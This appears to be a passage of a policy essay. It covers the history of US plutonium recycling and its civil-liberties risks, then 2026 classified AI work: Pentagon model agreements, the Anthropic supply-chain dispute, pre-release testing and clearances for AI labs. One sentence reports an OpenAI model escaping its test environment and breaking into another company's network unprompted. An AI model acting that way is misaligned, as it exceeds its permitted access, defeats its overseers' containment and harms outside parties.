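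Companies got a larger role in stages. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 let them own and operate reactors under license, and ten years later Congress let them own nuclear fuel. The AEC also encouraged them to try reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium and leftover uranium from spent fuel. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing*, the company later called Nuclear Fuel Services began extensive talks with the AEC in 1959. It ran a plant at West Valley, New York, from 1966 to 1972 and separated almost two tonnes of plutonium, much of it for the government. It then closed the plant to expand it and never reopened it. General Electric built a plant in Illinois that did not work, and a third plant, at Barnwell, South Carolina, never opened. The Congressional Research Service attributes the industry's failure to economic, technical and regulatory problems.

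Ayres conceded that these years had been calm, although at least one company lost bomb material during them. In 1965 the AEC found that more than 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs, was missing from a private fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Some officials came to suspect that Israel had obtained it, while others thought it had ended up in the plant's pipes, floors and waste. The FBI investigated the company's president, but prosecutors never charged anyone. The government did not search towns or impose a curfew. This is only partial evidence against Ayres, because officials never established that the uranium was stolen, and if it was, it had probably left the country before they began to look.

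In 1979 a worker at General Electric's fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, stole about 66 kilograms of uranium powder and demanded $100,000 for it. The FBI arrested him within days. Nobody could have made a bomb from this uranium, so the case shows only that ordinary police work can be enough when the danger is small.

By then the government was tightening security at private plants. The AEC's work had been divided between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which took over research. In March 1976 the two agencies formed a task force to improve protection at licensed plants that held significant amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Congress had also asked the NRC whether a federal force should guard nuclear material. The commission concluded that properly trained private guards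 would be as effective.

Today only two private plants, in Virginia and Tennessee, are licensed to hold large amounts of bomb-grade uranium. Both make fuel for the Navy's reactors and belong to the same company, BWX Technologies. The plants must have armed guards, and the NRC tests their security with mock attacks. Under the 1974 amendment that worried Ayres, employees with access to the uranium need government approval after a background investigation. The vetting he described took effect, but at very few companies.

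Guards and vetting do not always work. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12, a contractor-run weapons plant in Tennessee, and reached the wall of the building that stores its bomb-grade uranium. A jury convicted them of sabotage, but an appeals court threw out those convictions in 2015, and they went free after two years in prison. The ruling went against Ayres's expectation that judges would defer to the government when a bomb might be involved, but the activists had stolen nothing and the court faced no emergency.

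### How Ford and Carter stopped recycling

Ayres was forecasting what would happen if utilities recycled plutonium on a large scale. The AEC published a draft environmental statement on plutonium recycling in August 1974. After criticism from the president's environmental advisers, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to prepare a separate draft on safeguards, so that it could assess the security problem before allowing wide use of the fuel. Ayres had asked for such an assessment, but he also wanted the government to assess the harm to civil liberties.

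President Gerald Ford acted before the commission had finished. His *Statement on Nuclear Policy* (1976), issued five days before the presidential election, concluded that recycling should go ahead only if the world could overcome the danger of proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. According to PBS, the careful wording left Ford free to open the Barnwell plant if he won. He lost to Jimmy Carter, whose *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* (1977) deferred commercial recycling "indefinitely" and denied Barnwell federal money. The NRC ended its review that December.

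Carter's reasons were proliferation and economics, and his statement does not mention civil liberties. Domestic politics also played some part. *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981* (2002) recounts that, to gain credibility with environmentalists, he came out against reprocessing early in his campaign. The State Department's published records include advice to Ford that opponents of nuclear power were exploiting the uncertainty about reprocessing, and that six more states would vote on antinuclear measures in November; voters rejected all six.

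President Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but companies did not return to recycling. Clements (2024), an antinuclear campaigner in South Carolina, writes that an American prohibition has held ever since, which is true in practice but not as policy. Wagner (2024), the director of Idaho National Laboratory, told a House subcommittee that commercial recycling no longer violated US policy, and that nobody did it because using fuel once was considered cheaper.

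### Countries that did recycle

Carter said he did not want to stop countries that already had reprocessing plants, such as France and Germany, from using them, according to the newspaper report *America moves to limit nuclear fuel*. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, notes that a few countries have turned used fuel into new fuel for several decades. These countries are the best available test of what Ayres expected for the United States.

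France has gone furthest. It separates plutonium at La Hague, where Jungk had interviewed workers, and makes it into fuel at a southern plant called MELOX. Pochon oversaw the French Atomic Energy Commission's research for both sites. Trucks carry the plutonium about 1,000 kilometers between the two plants. In February 2003 Greenpeace activists stopped one of these trucks in Chalon-sur-Saône to show how easily they could find it. That summer the government issued an order that classified details of how nuclear material was moved and protected as defense secrets. Journalists and campaigners objected that they could go to prison for writing about trucks anyone could see on the road, and the government reworded the order in January 2004. The order was meant to guard plutonium, but it extended secrecy to people who had never agreed to it.

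French police also dealt harshly with some protests. In July 1977 tens of thousands of people marched against a plutonium-fueled reactor at Creys-Malville, and a police grenade killed a young teacher, Vital Michalon. But French police have used similar grenades against crowds with no connection to nuclear power, so his death may have been due more to French policing in general than to the reactor's use of plutonium.

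In 1976 a British royal commission under the physicist Brian Flowers gave a warning much like Ayres's. It feared that surveillance would gradually grow as plutonium accumulated, and that a single serious incident would lead to drastic measures. The government still approved a large new reprocessing plant two years later, after a 100-day public inquiry. Britain now has about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium, the largest stock in the world. It also has a special armed police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, though most British police officers do not carry guns. The force's officers have police powers within five kilometers of the sites they guard, and along the route when they escort nuclear material.

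For decades, Japan held tonnes of separated plutonium without requiring background checks on nuclear workers, and the private guards at its plants were unarmed. It was secretive about transport, though, and would not reveal the route of a ship that brought more than a tonne of plutonium from France in the winter of 1992 to 1993. Japan's choices are evidence against the idea that plutonium requires strict vetting, unless the country was lucky.

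Ayres was right that plutonium accounts would show gaps. In 2003 Japan said that a plant at Tokai had produced 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected over 25 years, about 3 percent of the total. In 2005 British accounts showed a gap of about 30 kilograms at Sellafield. Officials in both countries blamed measurement and said there was no sign of theft, and neither government searched homes. As at Apollo, an unexplained gap led to reassurance rather than panic. The emergency Ayres described seems to require clear evidence that someone has the plutonium, such as a ransom note, and no country that recycles plutonium has faced that.

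Germany used recycled plutonium but relied mostly on other countries to separate it. A 1990s study by the American National Academies described German policy as recycling all the plutonium from reprocessing, most of which took place under contracts with France and Britain. German companies had tried to build their own reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where police fought protesters for years, but abandoned it in 1989.

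All four countries still hold free elections and have independent courts, which is strong evidence against Jungk's prediction of a permanent surveillance state. It is weaker evidence that private companies can do the work safely, because the French and British governments owned nearly all of the companies that separated plutonium. The main private example, Japan Nuclear Fuel, belongs largely to electric utilities, and in 2024 it postponed the completion of its reprocessing plant for the 27th time.

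### Surplus plutonium for American companies

The United States may now create some of the conditions that Ayres had in mind. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to stop diluting and burying most of its surplus weapons plutonium and to offer it to industry as reactor fuel. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (2025), also made it national policy to promote recycling and reprocessing. It requires "the highest safeguards, safety, and security standards" but no assessment of the effect on civil liberties.

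In October 2025 the US Department of Energy offered companies 19.7 tonnes of surplus plutonium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US Department of Energy in negotiations with five companies over surplus plutonium* (2026). The Department of Energy (2026) announced that negotiations with Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear began on May 27, 2026. Companies that build processing plants must pay for them, and all participants must submit plans for transporting, storing and guarding the plutonium.

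Nilsen reported for CNN that the deal could give private companies access to weapons-grade plutonium for the first time. Contractors' employees have handled it at Los Alamos for decades, but always for the government. The new companies would use it for their own business, and some have never run a nuclear plant.

The quantity is large enough for Ayres's concerns to apply. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so 19.7 tonnes would be enough for almost 2,500. At the 0.5 percent error that the AEC tolerated in 1975, the companies' accounts could be wrong by nearly 100 kilograms, though modern instruments may be more accurate. The program is still much smaller than the one Ayres feared, because it involves five companies and a fixed stock of plutonium rather than an entire industry with a continuous supply.

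It could grow, however. The House Appropriations Committee has called for commercial reprocessing by 2033, according to Larson and Holt's *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025). In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a simpler way to license reprocessing plants, after abandoning an earlier attempt in 2021 because no company planned to apply. Under the NRC's *Modernizing Materials Licensing*, a plant that separates plutonium would still need a public hearing. Its builders would need a license before starting construction and could not be under foreign control. The proposal would also speed up the licensing of plutonium processing and fuel plants, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs*.

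Critics have focused on safety, waste and proliferation. Kovac's *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that experts considered the plan risky and that the United States had no reactors that could use such fuel. According to ClearanceJobs, former energy secretary Ernest Moniz warned that reprocessing could raise the risk of a security incident at a nuclear plant.

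In September 2026 three campaign groups threatened legal action over the plan. The South Carolina Environmental Law Project's *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026) announced a letter demanding the public review that federal environmental law requires. If the groups succeed, officials could use the review to consider civil liberties, as Ayres wanted.

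### Stolen designs and stolen plutonium

Governments have good reason to treat the theft of secrets differently from the theft of plutonium. The second premise of the argument from cleared contractors, that they guard technology that could cause a catastrophe, doesn't distinguish between guarding the two.

A stolen design usually does harm slowly. In the early 1970s the metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a private Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He left for Pakistan in 1975 with knowledge of the designs. Pakistan still had to find suppliers, build factories and make the machines work, which gave other governments years to interfere. It tested its first nuclear weapons in 1998. Stolen plutonium could do harm sooner because, according to Ayres, it is the only thing a small group lacks to make a bomb.

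A government also cannot recover a secret the way it can recover plutonium, which can only be in one place and is no longer a danger once found. In 1999 prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, with copying nuclear weapons data onto portable tapes. He said he had thrown the tapes away, and FBI agents later searched the local landfill for them. Even if they had found every tape, they could not have known whether a copy existed.

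Mass searches therefore make much more sense after a theft of plutonium than after a theft of a design, when the government puts pressure on suspects instead. Lee spent nine months in solitary confinement before he pleaded guilty to one of 59 charges and the judge apologized for the government's treatment of him.

Some stolen information is useful immediately. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Within a month someone had used one in WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted British hospitals and infected computers in about 150 countries. Such tools can do harm almost as quickly as plutonium, but no search can recover them. The sensible response was to patch vulnerable computers, which did not require the police to enter anyone's home.

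A defender of the contractor argument can reply that some cleared companies do guard bomb material, including those that run Y-12 and the two naval fuel plants. Khan's case also shows that slow harm can be catastrophic, since he later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The reply is correct, but it leaves the argument without most of its evidence. The 12,500 cleared facilities provide considerable evidence about guarding secrets, but only a handful of companies have experience relevant to what Ayres feared.

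### Whether control stayed inside the firms

Control has not always stayed inside the firms, as the phone companies' help with surveillance showed, but that help had little to do with guarding a dangerous technology.

A less familiar case fits the thesis better. In December 2005, U.S. News & World Report revealed that federal agents without warrants had been secretly checking radiation levels at more than 100 Muslim sites in the Washington area, including mosques, homes and businesses. Officials argued that the agents did not need warrants because they stayed in places open to the public, such as parking lots and driveways. Fear of nuclear terrorism had led the government to watch people who had no connection with nuclear work, even though no nuclear material had been stolen, which is close to what Ayres had predicted.

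The program also shows a way to search without entering houses, which Ayres had assumed police would have to do. Agents with sensitive detectors can check a street from a van, although they could miss a well-shielded bomb. This is less intrusive than a house-to-house search, but also cheap enough for a government to do for years without telling anyone.

The best reply to these examples is that democratic institutions limited the spread of control. Journalists exposed the radiation checks, Congress restricted the collection of calling records, and the French government reworded its secrecy order. These corrections count against Jungk, but they came after control had already spread, so they support the weaker claim that a free society can repair some of the damage afterward.

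### A condition that was never met

The United States never recycled plutonium on a large scale, so its record cannot refute Ayres's prediction. The record can count against Jungk and Hayes, however, because they made their claims about nuclear power in general, and the country has had about a hundred power reactors for most of the time since the late 1980s.

Critics of Ayres can point to Europe and Japan, where governments recycled plutonium and so at least partly met the condition. Recycling led to secrecy about transport and some additional policing, but civil liberties did not collapse. However, Ayres most feared the measures that would follow a successful theft, and no such theft is known to have occurred in these countries.

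Another reply is that avoiding plutonium recycling was a democratic choice. Elected presidents saw the danger and stopped it, so the technology forced nothing on anyone. This is a good answer to those who think societies must adopt whatever engineers can build, but it does not contradict Ayres, who wanted the country to make that choice before it depended on plutonium. Winner likewise thought that people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology and lose that freedom as they invest money and form habits.

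The choice was also easier than the reply suggests. Neither president justified it as a defense of liberty, and after 1981 the lack of recycling was due more to the market than to the law. If plutonium had been the cheapest fuel, utilities would have had a strong reason to demand it, and voters who had just rejected six antinuclear measures might not have accepted higher electricity bills to protect their privacy.

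### The record in Winner's grid

The evidence has very different effects on the four claims in the grid.

| Claim | What the record shows | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Internal requirement: the bomb needs a rigid chain of command | Private contractors build and store weapons parts under strict government control | Consistent with the claim, but no nuclear power has tried anything else |
| External requirement: wider use of nuclear power must lead to authoritarianism | The United States, France, Britain and Japan have used it for decades and remain democracies | Weakens it greatly |
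| Internal compatibility: large technical systems suit centralized management | Nuclear and cleared companies have clear hierarchies, partly because regulations demand them | Confirms it weakly |
| External compatibility: solar power suits a democratic and egalitarian society | Defense and nuclear contractors provide no evidence | Leaves it untouched |

Winner quotes Hayes as adding that safe reliance on nuclear power as the main source of energy might be possible "only in a totalitarian state." France is the closest to a direct test of this claim. It gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, though much less of its total energy, and it has changed governments through elections many times since 1977.

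The hierarchy inside companies is harder to interpret. Winner asks whether such a pattern comes from the technology or from authorities who impose it for their own purposes. Regulations require every cleared company to have a senior official accountable for security, whether it makes warheads or software for submarine pumps. Tidewell would have that official even if its engineers could run the project well without a boss. The contractor record therefore can't show how much hierarchy the technology needs.

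The record only partly supports Ayres's claim. The French secrecy order and the radiation checks in Washington are some evidence of the growing pressure he described, but not of the surrender he expected. The amount of plutonium in circulation matters as well as the amount in existence. Winner remarked that a ship at sea may need a captain and an obedient crew, while a ship at the dock needs only a caretaker. Most American surplus plutonium has been like the docked ship, sitting in guarded government storage. If the Energy Department completes its deals, companies will begin moving it between factories and reactors, where Ayres thought thieves would find their opportunities.

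## Classified work at AI companies in 2026

News reports often use "classified AI" for any secret government work at AI companies, a label that covers three arrangements that affect a company very differently.

In classified deployment, the government runs a finished model on a classified network. The users' questions and the model's answers are secret, but the company can sell the same model to other customers. In classified testing, officials examine a model with secret test questions or in a secure setting. They may keep the questions and scores secret, but the company still owns the model. Classified development would go much further, because the government would treat the training methods or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as secrets, and the people who build the model would need clearances.

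| Date in 2026 | Event | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | OpenAI amends its Pentagon contract for work on classified networks | Deployment |
| March 3 | The Pentagon declares Anthropic's Claude a supply-chain risk | Deployment |
| May 1 | The Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies for its classified networks | Deployment |
| May 5 | The Commerce Department announces testing agreements with three companies | Testing, which may be classified |
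| June 2 | The president orders a classified review of models' hacking abilities | Classified testing |
| August 5 | A senator asks for more federal oversight of unreleased models | Closest to classified development, but a proposal for oversight, not secrecy |

### Eight companies on classified networks

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI, the maker of the Grok models. Some reports list only seven companies because the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours after the others, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which hold information classified up to Secret, and Impact Level 7 networks, which hold more tightly restricted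 data.

The Pentagon called all eight "leading frontier artificial intelligence companies," but NVIDIA mainly makes chips, and Reflection had not yet released a model to the public. According to the Miami Herald, a Pentagon official told reporters that some of the companies had active contracts and others would sign formal ones later.

The announcement allows the military to put the models to "lawful operational use." In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that this phrase was almost all Congress knew about the terms. She argued that it sets a weak limit, because no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons and the department regularly buys commercial data about Americans. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements. At least one agreement may be stricter than the announcement suggests. The Commercial Dispatch reported that, according to a person familiar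 with that agreement, it calls for human oversight of missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for respect for constitutional rights.

Hundreds of Google employees had urged their chief executive that week to refuse classified work, arguing that secrecy could keep them from learning about harmful uses of what they had built. Their problem differs from that of cleared employees. A Google researcher without a clearance has not promised secrecy and can talk freely about the model, but has no way to find out what the military does with it.

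### The dispute with Anthropic

The list leaves out Anthropic, whose Claude models the military had been using on classified systems. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Anthropic's break with the Pentagon came while the company was negotiating a follow-up agreement for classified networks.

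Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the appeals court's opinion and the events behind the case. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26.

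On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk." Officials normally use that label for companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Anthropic learned of the decision by email the next day. On March 6 the Defense Department's chief information officer ordered the removal of the company's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

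The government's main argument is that the military, within the law, should decide how to use its own software. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, added that relying on a single company's model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute. A defender of the designation could also point out that a missile maker can't easily change a missile after delivery, while an AI company may be able to change how later versions of its model behave, and a commander might reasonably worry about a supplier that objects to the mission.

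Anthropic replies that refusing a customer's terms is not sabotage. In its petition to the appeals court, the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

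The courts have reached conflicting results, partly because the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a federal judge in Northern California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The other was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25 that court upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk of the kind the act covers. Anthropic therefore remained designated despite the California ruling.

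Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree. Morse relied on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

The Pentagon began moving its classified work off Claude without waiting for the courts. On September 10, Michael said that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 180-day limit, counted from March 6, had already expired on September 2, and missing it suggests that the military had come to depend deeply on Claude.

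### A supplier's freedom to set terms

The government did not compel Anthropic to sign, but Anthropic lost far more than one contract by refusing. A cleared company that leaves the NISP loses its classified work but can still sell ordinary products to the government and its contractors. For Anthropic, the designation also keeps Claude out of systems that other contractors run for the Pentagon, and the administration told federal agencies in general to stop using Anthropic's tools.

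The appeals court did not accept that every refusal is a security risk, since the department still had to show a danger that the act covers. But if the department can show one without evidence of hostility, as Anthropic says the ruling allows, almost any AI supplier could count as a risk. The secretary could then choose which suppliers to exclude, and one that objects to his terms would be an obvious choice. This seriously weakens the reply from consent, because an agreement is less voluntary when the government can punish a company for declining it.

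Anthropic had some bargaining power while the military relied on Claude, but lost much of it when competitors signed their own agreements. OpenAI says its agreement prohibits using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. If so, either the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that it had rejected when Anthropic proposed them, or OpenAI's wording allows the military to do more. Warren asked the Pentagon whether it had offered other companies terms that it had not offered Anthropic.

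Even a supplier that wins such limits may be unable to check whether they are followed. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the US military command in the Middle East used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

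### What The Intercept's lawsuit revealed

The contracts might show whether OpenAI got better terms, but the public has seen only parts of them. The Intercept and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages about the 2025 contracts and their amendments.

The documents describe a closer relationship than just selling software. All four companies were to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of coming models and take part in simulated crises with officials. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on its missions, threats and plans. Google was also to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI, in classified and unclassified sessions. An OpenAI amendment dated February 27 lets the company's engineers work alongside military staff, including at the commands that run operations.

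Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objected to the risk forecasts. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. The conflict is real, but outside assessors would still have to get some information about unreleased models from the companies.

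The documents give the least information about the limits. Officials blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment and the descriptions of work later added to the contracts, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' documents on classified networks.

In the most disputed passage, the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates," meaning one that rarely turns down a military request. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the clause in a draft, that the company rejected it, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, explains why this was hard to confirm. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the document wasn't marked as a draft. A government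 lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard that. OpenAI's account may well be true, but public visibility is poor, since more than 400 pages could not establish whether the clause was in force.

The Intercept is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. The lawsuit is a reason for caution about the outlet's interpretation of the documents, but less so about the documents themselves, which came from the Pentagon.

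### Facility clearances and cleared partners

An agreement to put a model on a classified network does not prove that the model's developer holds a facility clearance. Neither the Pentagon's May announcement nor The Intercept's account of the contracts mentions clearances. The omission is little evidence either way, because NISP rules forbid companies from advertising their facility clearances.

A company's other work is better evidence of whether it has a facility clearance. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a shared cloud contract that covers every level of classification, and SpaceX launches spy satellites. These companies could hardly do this work without a facility clearance for at least part of their business. OpenAI's contract places its engineers in military commands, where some would probably need personnel clearances, and a contractor's employees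 normally get those through a cleared employer. This suggests but does not prove that OpenAI or a subsidiary has or needs a facility clearance. The May agreement alone does not show whether NVIDIA or Reflection has one.

Anthropic relied at least partly on Palantir, a data-analysis company with long experience of intelligence work. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that Palantir would offer Claude on a system approved for Secret information. The military also used Claude in Maven, Palantir's system for intelligence and targeting. Under such an arrangement, the lab can supply a finished model and leave the secret data to its partner, so few or none of its own staff need clearances.

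A lab that does classified work directly can still limit how many people the work affects. It could put the work in a cleared subsidiary, as Tidewell could with its submarine project. Researchers in the parent company, including foreign citizens, could then train the next commercial model without clearances.

### Testing models before release

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, which began in 2024, continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

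By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies often give the testers versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that they can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise block. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A question about nuclear weapons design, for example, may itself be classified, in which case officials can't enter it on an ordinary company computer.

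The public may not learn the results of testing, although testing does not make a model secret. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office raised reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked about similar reports, and about reports that the center had removed documentation on its agreements with companies.

### The classified review of hacking abilities

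President Trump's order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a more secretive process. It directed agencies to develop a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

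There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, since criminals could use detailed offensive hacking problems to evaluate and improve their own systems. The government also creates the tests, so they meet the ownership condition for classification, which most private research does not.

The case for hiding the rules is weaker. The White House said it had finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. On August 3 five senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, asked six senior officials to explain the process within 30 days. In Senator Schiff's office's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they asked for:

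- the public standards for deciding when a model is too risky
- the legal authority for any restriction, and the officials responsible
- any role for independent experts in the tests
- a way for companies to receive notice, submit technical evidence and appeal
- the criteria for lifting a restriction, including how officials distinguish a fixable flaw from an unacceptable danger

The senators allowed for a classified annex, so they were not demanding that the government publish the tests. They argued that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models, which is partly a commercial argument. Public criteria would also help a company show that officials had treated it unfairly. As it stands, the order provides no appeal against the NSA director's decision and states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

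In September, twenty-eight advocacy groups, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, also called for the rules to be published. They warned in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reportedly read a draft and sent the White House joint comments, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*.

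Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the framework and related records. On October 30 the government told the group it had found 30 records (60 pages) and would not release any part of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page framework dated July 31, which the government withheld partly under the exemption for classified information. It is hard to see why every sentence of a voluntary program's rules would endanger national security if three companies had already commented on a draft. However, the final text may include technical thresholds that the draft did not. The lawsuit gives a judge a chance to examine the government's claim.

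Participation is legally voluntary. But the government also buys AI, funds research and controls exports, so a company may doubt that it can safely decline, especially after what happened to Anthropic.

### How close this comes to classified development

The June order does not cover classified development. It says that its section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing a model. That sentence does not limit the government's other powers, and ten days after the order the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

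Pressure for more oversight is growing because unreleased models have caused trouble. In July an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's network without being told to. In August *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), from the senator's office, urged the administration to get better information about such models and protect them from foreign adversaries. Officials could get that information by inspecting companies' safety records, but protecting the models from spies would bring the government closer to controlling who may work on them.

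Deployment could also lead to classified development on a small scale. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified tasks, already runs versions of commercial models tuned for government work. If the Pentagon paid a lab to train a model further on secret data, officials could probably classify the resulting weights, because the company would have produced them for the government. The engineers who did that training would need clearances, but their colleagues could keep improving the original model without one.

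## What placing AI development under facility clearances would require

The 2026 agreements let AI companies do secret work for the government while they train their commercial models under ordinary company security. Some security specialists think ordinary security is too weak for the models, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Their proposals range from voluntary help for labs to treating the most capable models as state secrets. A facility clearance is poorly suited to this because it protects secrets the government shares with a company, and a lab creates its most valuable secrets itself.

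### Who wants tighter security and who objects

The most detailed case comes from Gladstone AI, a company that has worked with the federal government on AI risks. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) drew on interviews with more than 100 people, including lab researchers and former intelligence officers. They concluded that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. A former OpenAI researcher told them that two flaws, left unfixed for months, would together have let someone copy the company's most valuable weights unnoticed. Most of the sources are anonymous and the published text omits many details, so outsiders cannot check the worst claims. But the threat is real, and a former Google engineer has already stolen AI trade secrets for Chinese companies.

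Harris and Harris want strict vetting of researchers, including questions about their relatives and travel, monitoring of their communications, and reviews of their personal phones and laptops. That is more than the NISP requires of most cleared employees. But they don't want labs to use the government's ordinary clearance process, which they consider too slow and too limited in the information it checks. They think private background-check companies could do the job better and faster.

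*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) comes closest to proposing clearances for labs. Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harms of excessive secrecy, would leave low-risk models unregulated. For the highest-risk models, staff would need federal clearances, and a new classification system would make the models and the methods for building them state secrets.

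According to Arnold, opponents argue that labs already have strong reasons to protect their work, and that the country will stay ahead by innovating quickly while export controls slow China down. The first argument is only partly convincing. A lab loses money if someone steals its weights, but the public bears much of the danger, so the lab has too little reason to pay for protection against a foreign intelligence service. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* recommends a milder remedy, designating frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them more government intelligence about threats and faster help after an attack.

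The Trump administration has chosen a mostly voluntary approach. In early June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The government may share intelligence with these companies, help vet their employees, and give them technical support similar to what it gives defense contractors. The rules are stricter for companies that sell to national security agencies. Those agencies must ensure that no supplier can disable or materially change a model they depend on without the government's approval. Where the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

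Labs are also acting on their own. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies responding to state-backed spying.

### What the government could classify

An invented lab called Northmere shows how the rules would apply. It has 2,000 employees, 600 of them researchers, and sells a chatbot to the public. It trained its newest model with investors' money and no classified data.

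The ownership condition in the current executive order would keep officials from classifying that model's weights. The order also covers information under the government's "control," which it defines as the originating agency's power to regulate access to the information. That provision would not cover the weights either, because Northmere, not an agency, originated them.

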